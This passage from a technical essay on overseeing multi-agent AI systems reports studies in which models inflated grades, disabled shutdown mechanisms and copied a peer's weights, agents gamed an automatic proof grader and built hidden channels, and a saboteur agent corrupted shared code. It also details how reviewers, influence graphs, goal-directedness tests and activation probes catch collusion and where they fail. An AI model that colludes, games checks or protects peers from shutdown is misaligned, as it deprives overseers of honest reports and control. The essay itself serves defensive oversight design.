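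This does not overturn the older threshold, which covers components that may lie in any way. The "malicious" agents here were weaker models, and the researchers picked questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. An honest weak model reports low confidence when it is unsure and can recognise a better answer, but a component with its own goal has no reason to do either.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each group had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. On common-sense questions, with every agent connected, Zheng and colleagues' method reduced the agents' average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%.

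In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent ignores the confidence that other agents claim and scores their answers itself. It discards up to a set number of answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, and then revises its answer. Average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. On harder mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 54.1%, while the earlier method lowered it from 52.7% to 42.3%.

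The new method works because agents can judge an answer by solving the problem themselves. That may not be possible in the software system, where a coder can argue that the product needs the library and there is no known correct answer. Agents that share a blind spot would also score the same false answer highly.

The operator can avoid most of these difficulties by having each reviewer submit its verdict to the gateway without discussion. The gateway should also hide the verdicts until all are in. As Ghanem notes, someone who sees another's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

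### Choosing a diverse set and measuring it again

Buying models from different vendors gives only weak evidence that they are independent. Vendors train on much of the same public text and code, build on the same base models, train models on one another's outputs and test them on the same problems. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. In Manrique and colleagues' study, models grouped by ability rather than vendor, and Claude Opus answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

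An operator can get better evidence in five steps:

1. Start with models that are each good enough for the job.
2. Remove models known to share a base model or to have learned from the same stronger model.
3. Give the remaining models the same flawed changes, including long and unusual ones, and record which flaws each model misses.
4. Choose the set that misses the fewest flaws together.
5. Repeat the test with new flaws whenever a vendor updates a model or the work changes.

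The third step is expensive if there are many candidates, and a cheaper comparison can shorten the list. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x and C(xy) that of two answers joined, their distance is

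(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. If they share many patterns and compress to only 550 bytes together, it is 0.3. Tieman and Markou then corrected for similarities that remained when they shuffled each answer's bytes, so the measure reflected the order of the text, not just which characters the models used.

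Pairs that were further apart shared fewer failures on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure. The link was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after the researchers accounted for ability and meaning, so the measure can help choose candidates for a proper test but cannot replace it. The experiment used models without tools or memory. The operator should test complete components, because shared instructions and notes can make different models fail alike.

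For a coder and a reviewer, Ghanem proposes a ratio:

ρ = (share of the coder's flaws that the reviewer misses) / (share of flaws from other sources that it misses).

A ρ of 1 indicates independence. If the reviewer misses 30 of 100 flaws written by the coder's model and 15 of 100 from other sources, ρ is 2, which suggests that the two models share blind spots. The two sets of flaws need to be about equally hard to find, or the ratio will be misleading. The operator can also compare how readily each model reports a peer.

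Such tests can reveal strong dependence fairly quickly. If all the reviewers miss the same 3% of flawed changes, a test with 300 flawed changes would produce about nine joint misses, while three independent reviewers who each miss 10% would probably produce none. Confirming that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% takes far more work, since the operator would need about 3,000 flawed changes without a joint miss to be 95% confident. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software on which lives depend, the required failure rates are so low that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

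A strategic component may also behave well throughout the test, so good results are weak evidence about whether it has a hidden goal. The operator can depend less on the reviewers by adding a check that is not a language model. For example, a fixed program could reject any change that uses a library missing from an approved list. The program has learned nothing from training data, and no coder can persuade it. Ghanem points out that such tools find only the kinds of flaw that someone wrote them to find. A coder could pass this check by copying the library's source code into the product, and the operator would again depend on the reviewers to notice.

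## Having components check one another when none is trusted

A reviewer that notices the unwanted library protects the product only if it reports the library and someone acts on the report. Mutual checking also fails if the components collude, so its value depends on how hard the operator can make it for them to collude.

### Drexler's case for mutual checking

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that several highly capable AI systems would not inevitably collude and act as one, as people who worry about advanced AI often assume. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column applies these conditions to the software system.

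| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | In the software system |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Several reviewers per change |
| A plan that survives some defectors | A plan that fails if anyone defects | One report is enough to hold a change |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposing goals | Reviewers on different models, one of them told to look for faults |
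| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Reviewers cannot message coders or each other |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Each review starts with no memory of earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Reviewers do not know who wrote a change or who else is checking it |

Drexler argues that operators already have practical reasons to choose the harder conditions. Competing proposals improve the answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a system with few links between its parts has fewer unwanted dependencies.

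He would also divide large projects by role. AI systems would compete to propose plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents would then carry out the steps, while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people. In the software system, a person would approve the planner's larger proposals before they became tasks.

### Yudkowsky's reply

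Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to lead to human extinction, answered Drexler in an online discussion. He considered a case where twenty systems are much smarter than their operators and all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it arrogant to expect that the operators could get the systems to betray one another anyway.

Such systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not direct opposites, because each system could prefer a share of the gains to being shut down. People could not take part because they cannot model the systems well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky added, they would not need the checkers, because they could build one AI that they knew would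 cooperate.

Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements of components resist collusion. A critic who wants to dismiss the whole approach has to show that every arrangement fails, not just some. Yudkowsky offered no such proof. He accepted that operators might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that those systems could do anything to stop someone else's stronger AI a few months later. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks can still be excellent at engineering, planning and security testing, so people could use them to build defences first.

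That last dispute is about protecting the world from other people's AI. The operator of a single composite system has a narrower problem, which is how confident each component can be that the others will stay silent. Suppose a component gains 10 points if nobody reports the plan, nothing if another component reports it, and 1 point if it reports the plan itself. If there are n other components and each stays silent with probability q, independently of the rest, silence pays when

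10 × qⁿ > 1.

q has to be above 32% with two others and above 77% with nine. More checkers therefore make collusion riskier, as Drexler argues. But components that can predict one another almost perfectly can collude however many of them there are, as Yudkowsky argues. Copies of one model are the easiest to predict, and Drexler accepted that for some purposes an operator has to treat several copies as a single source of information.

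Experiments with current models support both sides to some extent. Anthropic had agents that could talk to one another play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They failed to sustain cooperation that would have benefited them, so collusion is not inevitable. But mutual checking needs one component to speak up while the others stay silent, and these agents all acted alike.

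Yudkowsky also objected that AI systems that look for deception in other AI systems have to reason about minds and deceit, and they would need the same skills to collude. He would feel safer with an AI that thinks only about its technical task. An operator can partly follow this advice by asking reviewers to judge only the code, not the coder's possible intentions.

### How often every checker stays silent

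Suppose ten checkers see the same bad change and each reports it with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, they all stay silent with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Suppose each of ten checkers stays silent about a flaw 80% of the time. If they all decide alike, they are all silent at the same times, and the other nine add nothing to the first. Checkers miss the same flaws when their errors are correlated, and they also stay silent about flaws they have all seen when their decisions are correlated.

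The table assumes that copies of one model always decide alike and that different models decide independently. Most real sets of checkers would fall between these extremes.

| Different models among the ten checkers | Chance that all ten stay silent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Making each checker more likely to report can help more than adding checkers. If three independent models each report with probability 0.6, all three stay silent about 6% of the time, compared with about 11% for ten independent models that each report with probability 0.2.

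### Whether components report one another

Some models protect other models when they should be grading them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, the model had to grade another agent's financial results from A to C. The results were steady losses, which called for a C under the company's guidelines, and a C would lead to the agent's shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail.

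All eight models acted to protect the other agent in some cases, although nobody had asked them to and they had only learned about their past dealings with it. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, or copied the agent's weights (its learned parameters) to another server. They did this most for agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also for agents they recognised as uncooperative.

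*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently repeated the main tests with five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size varied. GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may instead be reluctant to give anyone a verdict with drastic consequences, although the experiment did not test why they acted this way. Some models, especially the two from Anthropic, at times openly refused to grade the agent. A refusal is much better for an operator than an inflated grade, because the operator can see it.

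*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that gives more reason for optimism. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), the researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They told the agents not to cheat and gave them a public message board, private messages and a shared library.

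The agents correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true, and the automatic grader accepted the proof. The system copied every accepted proof into the library, where other agents found the trick. Within half an hour, all 34 remaining problems had false solutions.

| What the agents did | Number out of 100 |
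|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9 |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5 |
| Objected or reported the cheating | 24 |
| Never noticed | 62 |

Whistleblowers outnumbered cheaters 24 to 14, although nobody had told any agent to police the others. One whistleblower tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report. All the agents ran on the same model, so copies of a model do not always make the same decision. Each agent had its own persona and read different messages at different times, which may explain why their decisions differed.

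The cheating was easier to report than a hidden goal would be. The false proofs were in a library that everyone could read. Each problem went to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents were losing problems to the cheaters and had their own reason to object. Unlike the graders in Potter and colleagues' scenarios, the whistleblowers also had no reason to think that reporting would get another agent shut down.

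The whistleblowers could warn others, boycott the task or complain to what they took to be the organisers, but they could not stop the cheating, and nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Some agents started to cheat after they saw others get away with it, and one decided that the threat of detection "now appears to be a bluff". A reporting channel that nobody monitors can therefore make things worse, because agents learn that nobody enforces the rules.

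The DeepMind researchers argue that agents without legitimate channels will build hidden ones. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, they recommend "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels". They also propose penalties that increase in steps, and rules that the agents help to make.

OpenAI's agents built hidden message boards, and the few that considered alerting a human during the Hugging Face attack never did, in some cases because they saw no way to. The DeepMind agents, however, already had open channels. These helped them notice the cheating but not stop it, and the trick spread through the library.

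This advice also seems to conflict with Drexler's, since he wants to limit communication. An operator can follow both by restricting what components send one another while still letting them report to a person. The operator could keep new work out of the shared library until someone has checked it, which would have slowed the spread of the trick in this case.

### Whether they notice, and whether anyone listens

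In the test with one unreliable source out of four, Anthropic also compared the agent's decisions with a simple rule that drops a source once its reports contradict two others. An operator could run this rule as a fixed program wherever reports overlap, instead of relying on a component to detect the unreliable source.

A checker that notices a problem also has to convince the others. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual agents.

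Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The vote often went wrong because agents did not mention what only they knew, or did not insist on it once the others agreed. If only one reviewer has seen the library, it may lose a vote in the same way, so it should send its evidence directly to whoever decides.

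Making every agent more sceptical would protect them from a lying source, but it would also make them less likely to believe a lone agent that is right.

Other tests show similar gaps. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) simulated agents that share a limited resource. Defences based on language models detected some kinds of uncooperative behaviour but largely missed others, and a single kind of such behaviour could collapse the system within one to seven rounds.

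#### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could do so, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Shehata and Li (2026) report in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* that simulated social pressure produces a similar effect in language models. The sepsis experiment, in which teams tested their program less often and overlooked missed patients, also measured which arrangements reduce this effect.

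Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. In a second version, they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and not just the part they were reviewing. None of these closed the gap between teams and single agents, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

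The table shows how much other arrangements raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain came from agents testing the program more, noticing more harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points | 74% |
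| One coder responsible for safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Specification and responsible coder | 32 points | 62% |

The gain from group chat could have been due to chance. The written specification did not lead agents to test more, but it probably made each coder more cautious about its own part, which would explain why it worked well when combined with a responsible coder.

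All the teams ran on Claude models, and another Claude model read the transcripts to judge what the agents had noticed, so the results may not carry over to other models. They are still a warning against relying on peer review alone. If reviewers overlook a danger that nobody is hiding, adding more reviewers may mainly lead each one to rely more on the others.

#### Peer influence

Checkers can also change their judgments when others do. Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes a test of this in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (2026). An agent in a finance team needed a file from a folder that its instructions barred it from opening. Before each step, it read messages that the researchers had written and attributed to ten teammates.

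Arguments for opening the folder made the agent less likely to break the rule against it. The agent broke the rule in 33% of runs without such arguments and in 9% to 17% with them. It broke the rule more often when teammates first agreed to follow it and later reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. In that series, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

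In more than 400 violations after such a reversal, the agent never named its teammates as a reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only the agent's account would miss the teammates' influence. The log therefore has to record which messages each component read before it acted.

Check Point sells software that restricts what agents can do, and the test covered one model in one situation. The size of the effect is still hard to dismiss, because the runs differed only in how many teammates changed their minds. A strategic coder could exploit this effect by having accomplices object to the library at first and then visibly give in. Reviewers that never see one another's verdicts are not exposed to this tactic.

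### Who checks whom

The operator should start by running each checker on a different model from the component it checks, because a monitor can favor a copy of itself. One checker should also have clear responsibility for the whole product, since the sepsis teams did better when one coder was responsible than when responsibility was shared.

That checker should not take orders from a component it checks. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which agents in junior roles were easier to persuade than senior ones and more likely to follow unsafe requests from above. If the planner assigns the reviewer's work, the reviewer may agree when the planner asks for the library. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside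 the normal chain of delegation raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent.

A checker with too much power is a danger of its own. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes eleven runs in which six agents on one small OpenAI model carried out a study of random networks. In six of the runs, one agent had secret instructions that presented five ways of distorting the results as scientific standards. The damage depended on its role:

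- **Running simulations.** Other agents could compare its data with what theory predicts. In one run, the auditor found the distortion in the code before it had produced any data, and the team left that part out of the study.
- **Analysing results.** The auditor objected to an undocumented change in the numbers. The saboteur documented the change but kept it, and the auditor approved the analysis.
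- **Auditing.** The saboteur used its authority to alter the other agents' code at least six times, and the final data was its corrupted version.

Eleven runs with one model are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. But the third case shows why a checker should be able to read everything and hold a release, but not change the work. The responsible coder in the sepsis experiment could edit any file, however, and a version that couldn't might help less.

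*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests rotating checkers, as regulators rotate their staff, so that no stable partnerships form. Potter and colleagues' tests support this, because models protected cooperative partners more strongly. But rotation also gives a persistent coder more chances to reach an accomplice. If one of five reviewers is an accomplice and each submission goes to a random reviewer, a coder that submits the same change ten times has an 89% chance of reaching the accomplice. The gateway should therefore send a rejected change back to the reviewer that rejected it, or require that reviewer's approval as well as the new reviewer's.

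### What the checker sees

A checker may change its verdict based on what the verdict will cause. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. In some records an operator wanted help with mass surveillance, and in others the work was meant to distress AI systems. The judge only had to decide whether the Claude model had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no.

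In the main version, the judge's instructions stated that developers would use records with that answer to train future models not to refuse. The table shows how often two judges gave the wrong answer in 90 attempts per combination.

| Instructions to the judge | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer will discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Same, with a stricter definition of following an instruction | 6.7% | 6.7% |
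| Same as the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| The wrong answer will discourage refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |

In the version in the last row, a wrong answer would discourage refusals, and both judges were far more accurate. The records were the same in every version, so the stated consequence caused the difference. Four judges from other companies were wrong in only 1% to 14% of cases in the main version, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Other models might distort their verdicts when different issues are at stake.

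An operator can draw three rules from this. The reviewer's instructions should not mention what happens to a component after a bad verdict. They should define a violation precisely, for example as "the change adds outside code that the bug report did not ask for". They should also let the reviewer decline, and a person should review every case it declines. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid answer 76% of the time, mostly because it refused, so that person could have many cases to review.

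Hiding the consequence from the reviewer has limits. Mythos Preview was still wrong 28% of the time when its instructions omitted it, and a strategic reviewer may guess that bad verdicts lead to resets.

The gateway should also remove the coder's name and its history with the reviewer. The reviewer needs the original request and the code itself, because a coder's summary can make the library sound necessary. In the network study, the auditor mostly checked whether agents had documented their methods, and less often whether the methods were justified. A reviewer should therefore have to run the code and report whether the change does anything nobody asked for.

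### Who receives reports and what they trigger

Reports should go through the gateway to a person, and no other component should be able to read, delay or delete them. If they went to the planner, a captured planner could ignore them and would learn which components sent them. The person should also confirm that each report has arrived, so that the components have evidence that someone is reading them.

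Governments break up cartels by rewarding the first member that confesses, and Idowu and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI agents that collude. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. An AI platform could waive the penalty for the first agent that reports a collusive plan, or pay a bounty to agents that expose others.

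Rewarding components for reporting one another works only if they value what the operator offers. A coder that cares only about its library has no use for a bounty, and a component that the operator resets every night may have little to lose. Components could also file false reports against rivals, punish colleagues that report them, or take turns to collude and confess so that they collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues describe these risks but do not test the scheme on language-model agents.

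The first response to a report should be mild and easy to reverse. The gateway can hold the change while a person reviews it, without shutting down the component that wrote it. Stronger evidence can lead to restricted communication and a full audit, and removal should be reserved for confirmed cases. Starting mildly limits the damage from false reports. It may also make components more willing to report, since the models in the peer-preservation tests were protecting agents from shutdown.

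The operator also has to decide how many checkers must report a change before a person inspects it. Suppose a person can inspect five of each day's 100 changes, and one of the 100 is bad. Ten independent checkers each report the bad change with probability 0.2 and each good change with probability 0.02. If more than five changes have enough reports, the person picks five of them at random.

| Reports required | Bad change gets enough reports | Honest changes that do too | Person inspects the bad change |
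|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 18 | 24% |
| Two | 62% | 1.6 | 62% |

Acting on a single report, as Drexler recommends, makes collusion hardest, but here it produces more reports than one person can handle. The stricter rule finds the bad change more than twice as often. If the person had time to inspect about 20 changes a day, acting on single reports would be better. If the ten checkers always made the same decision, the bad change would reach the person only 20% of the time under either rule.

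If a person can inspect only a limited number of reports, a strategic component can report many honest changes so that the person never reaches the bad one. To counter this, the operator can track how often each component's reports prove correct and inspect reports from the most reliable components first. The operator should not ignore any component completely, because even an unreliable checker may be the only one that has detected a real problem.

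Some inspections should be random, whether or not anyone has reported the change. Idowu and colleagues recommend this so that components cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny. If the person picks all five changes at random, a single bad change has a 5% chance of being inspected, and a coder that needs ten bad changes on different days has a 40% chance of having at least one inspected. These odds do not depend on any checker's willingness to report. If training has given every reviewer the same unwanted goal, none of them will report, and the operator will have to rely on random inspections and on measurements that do not require the components' cooperation, such as probes of a model's internal activity.

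## Measuring for signs that one component is steering the rest

An operator can look for capture even when no component reports it, by measuring how much of the system's work traces back to each component, testing whether a component keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances change, and examining a model's internal activity while it writes. Unlike an AI monitor that reads conversations, these measurements do not depend on a component's judgment, although a component may still try to distort them.

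### Who shapes whose work

An influence graph has an arrow from one component to another when the first component's work shaped the second's. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from an exposure graph, which records who read whose messages. The paper treats exposure as an upper limit on influence, because a message can influence only agents that have read it. Agents have limited attention, so many of the messages they read may have no effect.

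The operator can build an influence graph from the gateway's logs:

1. Record everything that each component reads and writes.
2. Draw an arrow when one component assigns work to another, or when a distinctive piece of its text reappears in the other's output.
3. Follow the arrows from each component through any intermediaries.
4. Divide the number of actions they lead to by the number of actions the other components took.

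A fixed program can match text, but it misses ideas that a component has reworded. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which a language model adds an arrow when a later step reused earlier work in a way connected to a failure. This can catch rewording, but the operator has to treat that model as an untrusted monitor too.

Suppose the planner in the software system creates 40 tasks in a week and each of the three coders writes 20 changes. The operator counts only tasks and changes, because they set the direction of the work. Coder 2 claims in a code comment that older products need the unwanted library. The tester quotes the comment in a report, the planner bases 10 tasks on the report, and the other two coders write 14 changes for those tasks. Nothing else traces back to coder 2 that week, so its share is 24 of the 80 tasks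 and changes made by other components, or 30%.

| Component | Tasks and changes by others | Traced to it in an ordinary week | Traced to it this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 60 | 60 (100%) | 60 (100%) |
| Coder 1 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 7 (9%) |
| Coder 2 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 24 (30%) |
| Coder 3 | 80 | 9 (11%) | 8 (10%) |
| Reviewer | 100 | 12 (12%) | 13 (13%) |
| Tester | 100 | 30 (30%) | 46 (46%) |
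| Deployer | 100 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Coder 2 sent nothing directly to the planner or the other coders, so a count of direct links would have given it a share of zero. The tester's share also rose, but the log shows that the tester only passed on a remark that first appeared in coder 2's work.

The operator should compare each component's share with its own past share, because a high share can be normal. The planner's is always 100% since it assigns all the work, so a better measure for it is the number of tasks that come from neither a bug report nor a test report. If that number is usually 2 out of 40 and rises to 12, the planner has started to add work of its own.

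Influence does not always leave matching text behind. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, instead estimate how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's, beyond what the other agent's own history already predicts:

influence of i on j = I(activity of i ; activity of j | history of j).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If coder 1 has used the library for months, a remark from coder 2 adds little to the prediction, so its measured influence is low. CASPIAN estimates this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and execution, then combines the results into a table of which components influence which others.

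It then tracks that table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strengths of the two main patterns of influence. A warning requires λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ all to rise. If λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and λ₂ from 0.4 to 0.9, the sum rises from 1.4 to 2.4 and the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough for a warning. After further checks, CASPIAN names the agent where the abnormal influence began, the one that amplified it most and the one that spread it across the network. Venkatesh and colleagues report that CASPIAN detected attacks more accurately than methods that read messages or analyse a graph of one channel, and added less than 1% to the running time.

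One component's activity can help predict another's without influencing it, however. For example, if the planner sends the same instruction to coder 1 and then to coder 2, coder 1's activity will help predict coder 2's. CASPIAN detects a rise, so it may also miss a component that already steers the system when monitoring starts.

#### Changing one output at a time

The operator can get better evidence of causation by changing a component's output and watching what happens. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, replace one agent's output with a valid answer that differs from it as much as possible, then let the rest of the system continue. They measure the change in the final output, correct it for the size of the change they made, and add a score for any change in which agents ran and in what order:

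corrected change = change in final output − (share of agents still to run × change in the agent's output).

Suppose four agents run in order, and we replace the second agent's output with one that differs from it by 0.4. The final output then changes by 0.6. Counting the altered agent, three of the four have yet to run, so the corrected change is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Across 30 systems, CAIR agreed with a reference ranking on the most influential agent 76% of the time, compared with 49% for the better of two measures based only on the layout of links. In systems with an orchestrator, those two measures always correctly identified it as the most influential agent, but they never matched the reference ranking's top two agents, while CAIR did so 65.5% of the time. The reference ranking was itself estimated from a statistical model of recorded runs.

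The same approach can show how strongly a coder sways the reviewer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compares how often one agent approves another's proposals with a baseline in which nobody has told the proposer to exert influence. The operator can't switch off a hidden goal to get that baseline, but can remove the coder's covering messages instead. If the reviewer approves 80 of 100 changes with the messages and 65 of the same 100 without them, the messages account for about 15 approvals.

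### Whether a component keeps reaching the same end

An influential component may just be good at its job. To find out whether coder 2 has a goal of its own, the operator can give it tasks with two equally good designs, A and B, and decide at random which design uses the library. A coder that has no goal involving the library will choose the library design about half the time, even if it always prefers design A, while a coder that is trying to keep the library will choose whichever design uses it.

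MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on this difference, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. If coder 2 chooses the library design with probability p,

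MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| How often the coder chooses the library design | MEG per task | How much better the goal predicts ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No better |
| 80% | 0.19 | About 7 times |
| 90% | 0.37 | About 40 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | About 1,000 times |

The scores add up over separate tasks, so a fairly short test can provide strong evidence. The operator also has to check whether the coder favors or avoids the library, because avoiding it 80% of the time gives the same score as choosing it 80% of the time.

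MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a component can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. Coder 2 can affect what customers receive only through merged code, so the operator can save time by testing it on merged code instead of waiting for a release.

The experiments used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell when more of the agent's moves were random. It also fell when the goal was easier to reach, because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. Similarly, if almost every sensible design uses the library, choosing it is very weak evidence of such an aim.

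MEG has two practical limits. The operator can't compute it from logs alone, because the calculation depends on what would have happened under other choices. The test therefore needs a working copy of the system. The score also covers only the outcomes the operator thought to measure. If coder 2 wants to slow down releases, a test about the library may give a score of zero.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that any behaviour fits several goals. Coder 2 might want this library, any library from the same supplier, or just to avoid rewriting old code. This objection matters less to an operator, who mainly needs to predict what coder 2 will do next and can narrow down the possible goals with more tests, such as offering another library from the same supplier.

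Their other objection, which is more serious for composite systems, is that MEG assumes other agents' decisions do not affect what the agent is trying to achieve. When two agents respond to each other, the model of cause and effect contains loops, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The operator can remove the loops by replacing coder 2's partners with fixed recordings, but then a coder that works by persuading its partners has little opportunity to reveal its goal.

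Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language-model agent that had to reach a target on a grid. It did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when they changed the layout without changing the difficulty. They also found a rough map of the agent's and target's positions in the model's internal activity, and the agent's actions broadly fitted that map. This is encouraging, but they had given the agent its goal, so they knew what to look for.

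#### Replacing the suspect

The operator can also copy the whole system, replace coder 2 in the copy with a coder that runs on a different model and has empty notes, and see whether the system returns to its task. Suppose 30% of all changes use the library before the replacement. If the share falls to 3% afterward, coder 2 was probably the cause. If it falls only to 28%, another component has the same goal or text elsewhere in the system is still leading components to pursue it. The operator should repeat the comparison several times because agents behave differently from run to run.

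Yang and colleagues recommend a narrower comparison that removes only the suspected link. If the harm stays the same, it did not depend on that link. If it shrinks, the link made it worse, and if it disappears, the components caused it only in combination. This comparison does not work for collusion, because components can't collude through a link that has been removed. The operator then has to keep the link and change something else, such as the model at one end.

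### What a probe can detect

While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. To train one for collusion, a researcher does the following:

1. Run many group discussions, with colluding agents in some and only honest agents in others.
2. Save each agent's activations from one or more layers (stages of the model's computation).
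3. Label each set of activations as colluding or honest.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups.
5. Score new activations by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.
6. Choose an alarm threshold that few honest agents exceed.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) combines agents' scores in several ways on NARCBench, a set of tests in which four agents work together and two of them may secretly collude. One method takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the lower two scores from the average of the higher two. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and 0.0, these methods give 2.1 and 1.8.

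Probes trained on committee discussions were applied to other tasks without retraining. In one task, an agent that counted cards at blackjack used ordinary table talk to signal the count to a partner. The best method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet, given the conversations and some examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

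Results were weaker on tasks such as sabotaging code reviews or manipulating a stock price. The best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding runs when false alarms were limited to 1%.

*When Agents Go Rogue* presents AcMAS, which averages the activations of agents known to be normal and measures how far each agent's activations are from that average. About 50 normal runs were enough for a good average. AcMAS had an F1 above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

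| | NARCBench probes | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open-weight models | gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-30B |
| Agents per system | 4, of which 2 collude | 8 to 80, with up to 40% compromised |
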